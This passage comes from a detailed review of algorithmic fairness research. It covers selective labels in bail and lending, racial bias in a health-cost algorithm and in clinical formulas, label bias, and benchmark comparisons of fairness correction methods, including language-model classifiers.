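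Kallus and Zhou propose a different kind of reweighting, which makes the people in the file resemble the population without adjusting the link between group and label. In the example, each low-scoring White person in the file would count nine times, which would restore the correct 10% rate. A fairness constraint could then use the corrected rates. A lender can calculate such weights if it has kept its rejected applications, but the police would need outside data, such as a census. The weights are also wrong if officers used unrecorded signals to decide whom to search. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even without such signals. For instance, no weight can compensate for a type of person whom officers never search.

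### Using lenient judges to estimate the missing outcomes

Bail decisions let researchers learn about the missing cases without assuming that the data record everything the decision-maker saw. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and researchers can observe misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) only among released defendants. In New York City, courts assign judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others.

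If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a good estimate of the rate for all defendants. No judge does, but researchers can extrapolate. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 29%, 32% and 35%, a straight line gives 38% for a judge who releases 100%. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applies this idea to 595,186 cases and 268 judges. It estimates that if everyone were released, about 35% of White defendants and 44% of Black defendants would commit misconduct. Among those actually released, the rates were 27% and 34%.

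An algorithm that predicted misconduct without using race recommended release for White defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An audit of released defendants alone would have found a gap only 1.2 points smaller, so selective labels hid little of the disparity.

A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), compares ways to remove such a gap. A conventional risk score, trained on released defendants, was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The paper's data repair edits each feature separately. If Black defendants average 0.5 more past convictions than White defendants with the same misconduct potential, the repair subtracts 0.5 from every Black defendant's count. This keeps differences that reflect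 a real difference in misconduct, which would be lost if the features were edited to make the groups' distributions identical.

The repair removed the racial gap, and the model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional score's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the two benefits came from different steps. Correcting for selection alone cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the gap. Repairing the features then removed the gap but made the model slightly less accurate. Constraining the training or adjusting the final scores worked about as well.

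All three methods also left little discrimination when the researchers used only released defendants and ignored selection. This is reassuring for bail, but it may not apply to police searches, where a much larger share of outcomes is missing. Judges released 72% of defendants, whereas officers searched fewer than one in ten of the people they stopped.

The bail results also depend on the label, which counts new arrests and so may reflect biased policing. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which makes this less of a worry. The repair uses each defendant's race, which might itself count as unlawful discrimination.

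### When no one assigned cases at random

Most lenders have no equivalent of randomly assigned judges, and checking fairness only among approved applicants can be useless. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal opportunity always appears to hold among approved applicants, because the lender approved everyone in the sample, including all who repaid.

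Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are good. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of group A and 60% of group B, and its model overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 points in both groups. The estimated base rate is then 2 points too high for A and 6 points too high for B, which would make a real gap look 4 points smaller. Rambachan and Roth's argument gives a reason to expect such overestimates when loan officers used information the model lacks. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that encourages a lender to vary its approvals and learn from the results. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair as one given every outcome. A lender could do this with small loans and accept some defaults, but police could not reasonably search people without suspicion just to improve a data set.

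Some conclusions require no assumption about how the selection happened. Demographic parity depends only on decisions, so a lender can measure it without knowing who would have repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use this to test whether an existing yes-or-no rule could be improved. In some cases, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no further from demographic parity, whatever the missing outcomes are. If no such alternative exists, the lender needs more outcome data or an assumption about the people it refused.

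## Health care: choosing what to predict and which records to trust

A model can go wrong even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, commercial software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one widely used product passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected. The software predicted patients' costs, but the programme was meant for those who needed the most care.

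### A ranking by cost

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

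Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' later medical records and bills, so they could compare people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness among Black patients at any given score.

At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year, slightly more than the $4,995 for White patients. A hospital that checked the software's calibration against costs, which it was built to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

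Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to distrust and discrimination within the health system. The bills were accurate, but because access to care was unequal, low spending could mean either good health or poor access.

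Several standard corrections would have made matters worse. Black patients were much sicker on average, so they cost more than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), even though they cost less than equally sick White patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Demographic parity would have cut their share of places to 11.9%. Kamiran and Calders' reweighting would probably have reduced their share too, because it would have given less weight to high-cost Black patients.

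### Where the 46.5% comes from

Obermeyer and colleagues report in their abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that involved no new model, so it does not measure the effect of retraining the software to predict health. They compared the White patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally sick.

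No hospital could select patients this way, because the swaps use illnesses recorded in the year the software is meant to predict. The swaps also only replace White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient just below the cut-off is never selected. If a model ranked everyone by need, Black patients would probably make up less than 46.5% of those selected.

In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up.

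| How patients were ranked | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 17.7% | not given | not given |
| Original score, after the simulated swaps | 46.5% | not given | not given |
| New model of total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| New model of avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
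| New model of chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models of total costs and chronic conditions share the same data and method, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is the effect of changing the target. The patients selected by the chronic conditions model had about 40% more illness and about a quarter less spending than those selected by the total costs model.

The best target depends on the programme's purpose. Such programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs. The number of chronic conditions is closer to what most people mean by need, but a count of diagnoses misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people with poor access to care. Using any of the three targets also means assuming that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most from the programme.

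The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index combining predicted health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. These figures measure the health gap at equal scores, so they don't directly show how many more Black patients would get into the programme.

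Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from those with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that fixing this kind of bias requires better labels, not a new way of training. Their results support this for the hospital, whose records already contained a better label, but Amsterdam's welfare office had no better label in its records.

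### Taking race out of kidney and lung formulas

The cost software did not use race, but many clinical formulas have. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from formulas that use race.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. Two common formulas multiplied the estimate by 1.159 or 1.210 for Black patients, according to HCPLive (2026). In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If the estimate was 18 before the adjustment, a White patient could start building up time, but even the smaller multiplier would raise a Black patient's estimate to 20.9, too high to start.

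The US transplant network banned the race term in July 2022, according to a slide presentation from SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry. In January 2023 the network began backdating the waiting time of Black patients whom the old formulas had delayed. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers then compared transplant rates before and after the backdating, using 181,314 candidates. More than 21,000 were credited with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black patients rose immediately by 5.3 per 1,000 listings and then levelled off.

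Donated kidneys are scarce, and moving some patients up a waiting list moves others down. But the overall transplant rate rose during the study, which may have reduced the effect on the other patients.

The remedy also depends on records, because a hospital can backdate a patient's waiting time only if it has an old test result that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital. Only 109 received extra time, and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Those who received no extra time were more likely to have only recent blood tests, taken during dialysis. If they had reached specialists late, the patients whom the health system had served worst may also have been the least likely to have the records they needed.

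Lung tests raise a harder question because they compare a patient's breathing with that of healthy people. The older equations set a lower normal value for Black patients. That value may accurately describe the healthy Black people whom researchers measured, but if pollution or poverty had already damaged their lungs, the equations would count that damage as normal.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* gives a good reason to stop adjusting lung function equations for race. It cites research in which low lung function carried a similar risk of death regardless of race, and in which adjusting for race did not improve predictions of clinical events. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023.

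In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, these equations raised the number of Black patients classed as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%. That change could help someone get earlier treatment or a larger disability payment, but it could also disqualify them from working as a firefighter. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* notes that billions of dollars could be allocated differently, although the Department of Veterans Affairs expects a smaller effect. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, argue that doctors should re-examine decisions based on fixed thresholds, because all reference equations have limitations. This seems right, since a cut-off chosen for one equation may not suit another.

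### Using race to discount an unreliable record

Removing race from clinical algorithms can also hurt Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Family history is a standard risk factor, but earlier research found that it is better documented for White patients. In the study, 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants had a slightly higher rate of the cancer. They were also more likely to say they did not know their family history.

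A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing cancer within ten years among White participants, but with no measurable difference among Black participants. A model that does not use race must give family history the same weight for everyone. Zink and colleagues compared such a model with one that included race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups. The table shows the odds each model assigns to otherwise similar people, relative to a White person with no reported family history.

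| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1 | 1 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the sample it rated at highest risk, compared with 74.4% for the model that included race. If doctors used these scores to recommend screening, leaving out race would lead them to screen fewer Black patients. But including race only slightly improved how accurately the model ranked Black participants by risk, from 0.608 to 0.611 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

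Unreliable family histories probably explain little of the shift. Most of it must come from the higher odds that the second model gives to the 94% of Black participants who reported no family history. If another 5 in every 100 Black participants had an unreported family history that raised their odds by 80%, the average odds among those with no reported history would rise by only about 4%, not 38%. Under-reporting alone also cannot explain why family history predicted nothing among Black participants, because those who did report one should still have been at higher risk.

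Zink and colleagues say that the higher odds probably also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment. So race seems to have helped mainly as a proxy for causes of cancer that the other features did not capture. But they are still right that if a feature is less reliable for one group, a model needs group membership as an input to give the feature less weight for that group.

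### When an informative feature makes decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a label is a biased proxy, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the proxy but worsen its predictions of what the user wants to know. The usual advice to give a model every available feature, on the grounds that it will learn to ignore the useless ones, can therefore fail.

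Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Imagine two people who were each arrested twice last year. One lives in a heavily policed district, where police catch half of all offences, and the other in a district where they catch a fifth. The first person probably committed about 4 offences and the second about 10. Suppose the average in both districts is 6 offences, and people's behaviour tends to move halfway back to the average.

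| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that uses the district will correctly predict more arrests for the first person. But a judge who treats the prediction as a risk of crime will consider the wrong person more dangerous. A model that uses only past arrests would rate the two equally, which is also wrong, but less so.

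Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The same holds if it has no correlation with the true outcome at all. This simple version of their result applies to a single feature that enters the model linearly. In that case, their more general formula reduces to:

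change in squared error = V × c × (c − 2b)

Among otherwise similar people, c is how much the proxy rises with each unit of the feature, b is how much the true outcome rises, and V is how much the feature varies. A positive result means that adding the feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. If c is positive, this happens whenever b is less than half of c. A feature can therefore make predictions worse even when b is also positive, because the model gives the feature too much weight.

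However, b depends on the true outcome, which the user usually cannot observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county to simulate their future offences under different assumptions. The model without location did better when the simulation assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the model with location did better when it assumed they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data could not show which assumption was true.

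They also returned to the hospital programme, using the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted future costs, one using 150 features and the other using only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. So a hospital with no better label than cost could still have chosen patients better by removing features.

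This test does not isolate the effect of race, because the smaller model left out several things at once. But the earlier figures suggest that adding race to a model of costs would tend to lower Black patients' scores, because they cost less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Nothing in the hospital's data suggests that they would be healthier the next year. In the cancer study, the label was a diagnosis of cancer, which is much closer to what doctors want to know, and including race raised the scores of Black participants, who did have more cancer. Zink and colleagues agree that adjusting for race may not help when a model predicts a biased label.

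### Checking the label before the features

To measure need better, a hospital could ask doctors who don't know the scores to examine random samples of Black and White patients, a few hundred people in all, and rate how much help each person needs. If Black patients need more help than White patients with the same score, the hospital should then check whether the scores predict the recorded label equally well for both groups. If they do, as they did when the label was cost, the label is probably the source of the bias, and a fairness constraint that relies on it would not help.

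If the label proved sound, the hospital could test each important feature separately in each group, as Zink and colleagues did with family history. A feature that predicts well for White patients and poorly for Black patients may be badly recorded, or it may have a different relationship to the illness in each group. Interviewing some patients again or checking their relatives' medical records would help show which explanation is right. The best remedy would be better records, but letting the model weigh the feature differently by group would be a reasonable substitute where the law allows it.

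The hospital could use the same sample to test whether a doubtful feature belongs in the model. It would train the model on the ordinary label with and without the feature, then compare both versions' predictions with the doctors' ratings. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this kind of check even when the sample is too small to train a model on. They advise particular caution with features that have no obvious direct connection to the risk.

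For crime, nobody can collect such a sample, because many offences are never discovered. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions. If a feature helps under some assumptions and does harm under others, more arrest records will not settle whether to use it, but surveys or other evidence from outside the police files might.

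## Benchmark studies that compare the methods

Benchmark studies run many methods on the same data sets, whereas the hospital, bail and policing studies each tested a few corrections on one kind of record. The benchmarks differ on which method works best. A comparison of 11,000 models favours separate cut-offs for each group, while a study for a 2026 software-engineering conference favours a form of data repair. Most benchmarks measure accuracy against labels that may carry the same bias as the training data.

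### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two common mistakes made threshold adjustment look worse than it is. Researchers often compared it with methods that started from a better underlying model. They also usually required threshold adjustment to equalise the groups' error rates exactly but let the other method leave a gap, which makes high accuracy easier to achieve.

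Suppose a paper reports that a new training method is 80% accurate with a five-point gap in error rates between groups, and that threshold adjustment is 78% accurate with no gap. These figures do not show which is better. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocess" the new model. They keep its scores but give each group the threshold that maximizes accuracy, ignoring fairness. Say this raises the model's accuracy to 83%, which they can compare directly with the accuracy of an ordinary model. They then move the thresholds until the gap is five points again. If accuracy is now 81%, adjusting the thresholds has produced a more accurate model than the new method did, from the same scores and with the same gap.

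They tested this on five prediction tasks from a large US census survey, such as income or employment, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. For each task they trained 1,000 models, using 50 randomly chosen settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. The fairness methods included two forms of data repair and three of fairness-aware training, among them both versions of the reductions method. The goal was equalized odds across four racial groups. They then repeated the tests with only Black and White people, and on a medical survey of 49,075 people, for a total of 11,000 models.

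For each task, Cruz and Hardt picked the most accurate model after unprocessing and adjusted its cut-offs to allow gaps of different sizes. The adjusted model matched or beat all the other models at every gap size, within the margin of error. Finding the cut-offs usually took a few seconds, whereas the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long to train as an ordinary model.

The data-repair methods did worst. One, "learned fair representations", re-encodes people's features to hide their group. It could achieve small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy. The other, a "correlation remover", removes the part of each feature that correlates with group membership, and it also did poorly on its own. But on two of the five tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was trained on data from the correlation remover. The best procedure on those tasks was to repair the data and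 then adjust the cut-offs, although with 1,000 candidates, the top result may be partly due to chance.

Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighting or label changing. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods, including label changing and resampling, and found that data repair struggled to reach very small gaps however strongly it was applied. In one test, the models predicted who had public health insurance, and each group's rate of positive predictions had to be within 10% of the average for sex, age and race at once. Only threshold adjustment and the reductions method managed this. Threshold adjustment was 77.5% accurate, close to the uncorrected model's 78.8%, while the reductions method was 49.6% accurate and varied a lot between runs. The weakness of data repair in this benchmark fits the lender's example, in which reweighting removed the gap from the file without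 changing any decisions.

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared only fairness-aware training methods, in 45,079 experiments on 14 data sets. HSIC, which penalises statistical dependence between a model's predictions and group membership, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Researchers had rarely used it as a comparison before. Changing the strength of the fairness requirement had a predictable effect with most methods. The exception was adversarial training, which its inventors had described as touchy. The benchmark did not include threshold adjustment, so it does not show whether HSIC would have done better than separate cut-offs for each group.

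### Why adjusting the cut-offs can be enough

A *Bayes-optimal* score equals the true chance of the outcome given all the data the model receives about a person. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to Bayes-optimal, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates.

If two applicants in group B each have a 60% chance of repaying, one because of a steady income and the other because of savings, approving either adds the same expected number of good and bad loans. They are therefore interchangeable for accuracy and equalized odds, and the lender needs only each applicant's score and group. The other features matter only for making the score accurate, which is already the aim of ordinary training.

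The argument fails when the scores are poor. In a hypothetical example, a lender's model can use only one feature. Income predicts repayment very well in group A and not at all in group B, while savings predict it fairly well in both. If A is much larger, ordinary training will produce a model that uses income, and no cut-off can separate B's repayers from its defaulters. A fairness requirement during training could make the model use savings instead. Earlier researchers had constructed cases where threshold adjustment falls short, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their data. They suggest that modern methods produce nearly optimal scores for tabular data. They did not test images or text, where this may not be true.

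Cruz and Hardt also show that if scores are calibrated within each group, the cheapest cut-off is the same for all groups:

cut-off = cost of a bad approval / (cost of a bad approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

If a default costs a lender 7 and refusing a good borrower costs it 3, the cheapest rule is to approve applicants whose probability of repayment is at least 70%. Setting different cut-offs for different groups is then a deliberate departure from that rule, and the lender can calculate the added cost.

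Using separate cut-offs requires knowing each applicant's group, so Cruz and Hardt's results don't show what a lender should do if it isn't allowed to use race. Their study also covers only equalized odds. Threshold adjustment produces decisions rather than scores, so it is less suitable for a caseworker who wants a score. When Defrance and colleagues judged methods by how well their outputs ranked people, threshold adjustment scored about 69% and the best training method scored 81%, where 50% is chance.

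### Data repair that changes the group column

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, found that data repair could do better than several leading alternatives. They note that data repair works with any type of model but has usually been less effective than correcting a model's outputs. Their method, Correlation Tuning, changes the recorded group of some people but not their features or outcomes. It records some people in the better-off group who had the favourable outcome as members of the other group, until that outcome is equally common in both.

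For the lender with 800 past loans, the number of records to change is

k = (A repaid × B defaulted − A defaulted × B repaid) / all defaulted

which is (250 × 250 − 150 × 150) / 400 = 100. The lender would pick 100 of A's repayers at random and record them as members of B. The file would then show 150 repayments and 150 defaults in A, and 250 of each in B. A model that uses group membership would predict an 87% chance of repayment for B's high credit band and 64% for A's, although both bands repaid at 75%. The prediction for B's low band would rise only from 25% to 27%, so with a cut-off of 50% the lender would still make the same decisions.

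A second version of the method searches for the number of changes that gives the best combination of accuracy and fairness, instead of stopping when the groups are equal. This lets it compensate for proxies among the other features.

Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks from five data sets, covering income, reoffending, credit-card default and the use of medical care. They used six types of model and 20 random splits of each data set. On average, the second version cut the gap in approval rates by 47% and the gap in true positive rates by 51%, with little loss of accuracy. For example, a simple model of census income identified 18% of high-earning women before the repair and 36% afterwards, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 81%. The gap between men and women shrank from 27 points to 2, which implies that the rate for men fell from about 45% to the mid-30s.

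The second version of Correlation Tuning improved fairness in 97.8% of comparisons, compared with 92.2% for MirrorFair, the strongest of five rival methods. MirrorFair trains another model on data in which everyone's group is switched, and combines the two models' predictions. Correlation Tuning also changed the gap in approval rates by less than 1% for the characteristic it was not correcting, such as race when it was correcting for sex. Two methods that add artificial records, Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, roughly doubled that gap.

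This is good evidence that data repair need not reduce accuracy much. But because Correlation Tuning changes only the group column, it can affect only models that use group membership as an input. A lender that leaves race out of its model would get the same model with or without the repair. The method therefore lacks one of the usual advantages of data repair. Its effect resembles that of separate cut-offs, because it trains the model to give members of group B more favourable scores. None of the five methods it was compared with sets separate cut-offs, so the results do not contradict Cruz and Hardt's. The second version also optimises the three fairness measures that the study uses to evaluate it.

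### Conventional methods and language models

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether large language models could do better than Correlation Tuning or a method that corrects a model's final decisions. They compared eight conventional methods with eight that use language models, on six tasks about income, reoffending and credit-card default. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives these figures.

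| Method | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional models, no correction | 76.9% | 11.2 points |
| Correlation Tuning | 76.8% | 3.2 points |
| MirrorFair | 76.9% | 6.1 points |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 12.0 points |
| Changing decisions to equalise error rates | 74.9% | 2.6 points |
| Language models, average of eight methods | 68.7% | 15.2 points |

In this comparison, data repair removed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the model's decisions removed slightly more of the gap but lowered accuracy by two points. The decision-changing method tested here works on yes-or-no outputs and tries to make the error rates equal. Cruz and Hardt's version uses the full range of scores and can allow a small gap, so it might have lost less accuracy. Two of the people who developed Correlation Tuning also worked on this comparison.

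The language-model methods turn each person's record into a sentence and prompt the model for a prediction after showing it 16 examples. They try to make the predictions fairer through the choice of examples, for instance by taking half of them from the disadvantaged group. With GPT-4o-mini, these methods were significantly less fair than the conventional ones in 13 of 18 comparisons and predicted significantly worse in 20 of 24. With four stronger models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-v3.2, the conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons on the two income tasks. Newer language models might do better.

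Earlier studies reported more promising results for language models, but Li and colleagues point out that those studies used test sets with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such a test set to a random sample, the gap in approval rates grew by 138%. A larger gap is expected because the groups in a balanced set have equal base rates, so a perfect model would have no gap. In a random sample, men are more likely than women to have high incomes, so an accurate model will approve men at a higher rate.

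The gap in true positive rates also grew, by 50%, but probably for another reason. Balancing a test set changes how many high-earning women it contains, but not how often a model recognises them. A balanced sample of 512 people contains 128 high-earning women, whereas a random one contains only about 19, which is few enough for chance alone to produce a large gap.

Li and colleagues also trained language models on the full data sets instead of showing them 16 examples. This helped a lot, but the models were still not significantly fairer than conventional methods in any comparison, and they predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

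### Who gains and who loses

A smaller gap can mean that one group gained, the other lost, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks, each involving a single characteristic such as sex or race, and measured each group's results separately. Of the 256 combinations of method and task, the better-off group's true positive rate fell significantly in 130 and rose in 19. The worse-off group's rate rose in 142 and fell in 11. The table shows average true positive rates for some of the methods.

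| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Fair-SMOTE (adds artificial records) | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Changing decisions to equalise error rates | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Chen and colleagues call this pattern "zero-sum" and contrast it with levelling down. In earlier studies of image and language models, levelling down meant that fairness methods hurt every group, or hurt the best-off without helping the worst-off. One explanation is that such large models can satisfy a fairness requirement by memorising the training data, and then do badly on new cases. Chen and colleagues' models did not memorise their data, since they still got about 9% of the training examples wrong.

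But their own counts show that levelling down also happens with tabular data. Changing decisions to equalise error rates significantly lowered the better-off group's true positive rate in 19 of the 32 tasks, but significantly raised the worse-off group's in only 14. In at least five tasks, then, the better-off group lost and the worse-off group had no significant gain. The other methods are not exactly "zero-sum" either. With Fair-SMOTE, the worse-off group gained more than twice as much as the better-off group lost.

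Changing decisions to equalise error rates also raised the worse-off group's false positive rate, from 22.9% to 28.7%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a benefit to the group, because a false positive is a favourable decision for someone who does not qualify. But for a borrower, it may mean a loan that ends in default.

They then tried using MirrorFair's predictions only for the worse-off group and leaving the other group's decisions unchanged. The worse-off group did as well as under ordinary MirrorFair, the better-off group lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same. The gap in approval rates was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in 16 of the 32 tasks, so this version would look worse in a study that reported only gaps. The approach resembles the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. It increased the overall approval rate by 3.3 percentage points,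 compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair, so it would not suit a lender with a fixed number of loans to make.

### Test labels with the same bias

Researchers usually train a model on one part of a data set and test it on the rest. Any bias in the labels is then in both parts, so a model that repeats the labeling errors can score higher than one that is always right. Some or all of the accuracy that a fair model appears to lose may therefore be disagreement with wrong records, as it was for the lender if 100 of the recorded defaults never happened.

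In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argued that researchers acknowledge biased labels when designing fair models but forget about them when testing. Since real data rarely come with a second, unbiased set of labels, they simulated some, using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They then trained a series of models with increasingly strong fairness requirements. As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones.

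The simulation assumes that true outcomes are unrelated to group membership, so it cannot show how often this happens in practice. Wick and colleagues say that their conclusions may not apply where the assumption is false, and that enforcing fairness could then reduce accuracy. The assumption did not quite guarantee the result, though, because a model that guesses at random is fair but inaccurate. According to NeurIPS's review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers were dissatisfied with the experiments but found the ideas more interesting than those in most papers.

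Wick and colleagues also proposed a training method that uses people whose outcomes nobody knows. It adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = (average predicted chance in one group − average predicted chance in the other)²

Calculating the penalty requires no labels, so a lender could include refused applicants in the calculation. In simulations, the method handled both unrepresentative training data and biased labels, while other fairness methods handled only biased labels. But the method pushes the groups' average predictions together even if the groups really differ.

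Of the seven earlier benchmarks that Defrance and colleagues list, only one had both biased and unbiased labels, and its data were synthetic. Their study used the student data described earlier, which contain both people's biased guesses about exam results and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The ranking of the methods also changed, and those with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the cleaner ones. This makes sense, because a method that loses little accuracy on biased labels may still reproduce much of the bias.

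This is the most direct evidence that ordinary benchmarks can lead people to choose the wrong method, but it comes from only 856 students. If a fifth of them were in the test set, a single accuracy figure of around 70% would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Defrance and colleagues averaged over five random splits, but this only partly reduces the uncertainty because the splits reuse the same students. The bias in the guesses was also deliberate, so it may be stronger or simpler than the bias in a lender's records.

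The problem is probably smaller in Cruz and Hardt's main tests. Their labels came from a survey that asks people about their income, work and similar matters, and Defrance and colleagues regard these labels as free of label bias. But because the tests mostly use accurate records of an unequal society, they provide little evidence about data repair when one group's repayments are missing or wrong, which is where repair has the best chance of helping.

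### Different data sets and different random splits

Even with good labels, the choice of data can determine the result. Han and colleagues trained models with no fairness correction on each data set ten times, changing the random split and the starting point of training. On US census data, the gap in favourable predictions between men and women was 16.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On a widely used German credit data set of 1,000 people, the gap was 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A researcher could easily get a gap of 11 points on one split of the German data and 3 on another without correcting anything.

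Han and colleagues advise against testing fairness methods on the German file or on a version of the census data in which the gap between racial groups was only 1.4 points, which left little for any method to correct. A model that gave everyone in that version of the census data the more common label would be right 94% of the time. Cruz and Hardt also avoided the German file, because its records date from 1973 to 1975 and do not reliably show each person's sex. They excluded the COMPAS data because of serious problems with how it was collected.

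Many studies still use these files. The German credit data account for a quarter of Chen and colleagues' 32 tasks. Their 20 random splits and significance tests offer some protection, but repeatedly splitting the same 1,000 people can't show whether a result would hold for other borrowers. How the data are prepared also matters. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for the older census data differed by up to 17 percentage points between papers, far more than most fairness corrections reduce accuracy.

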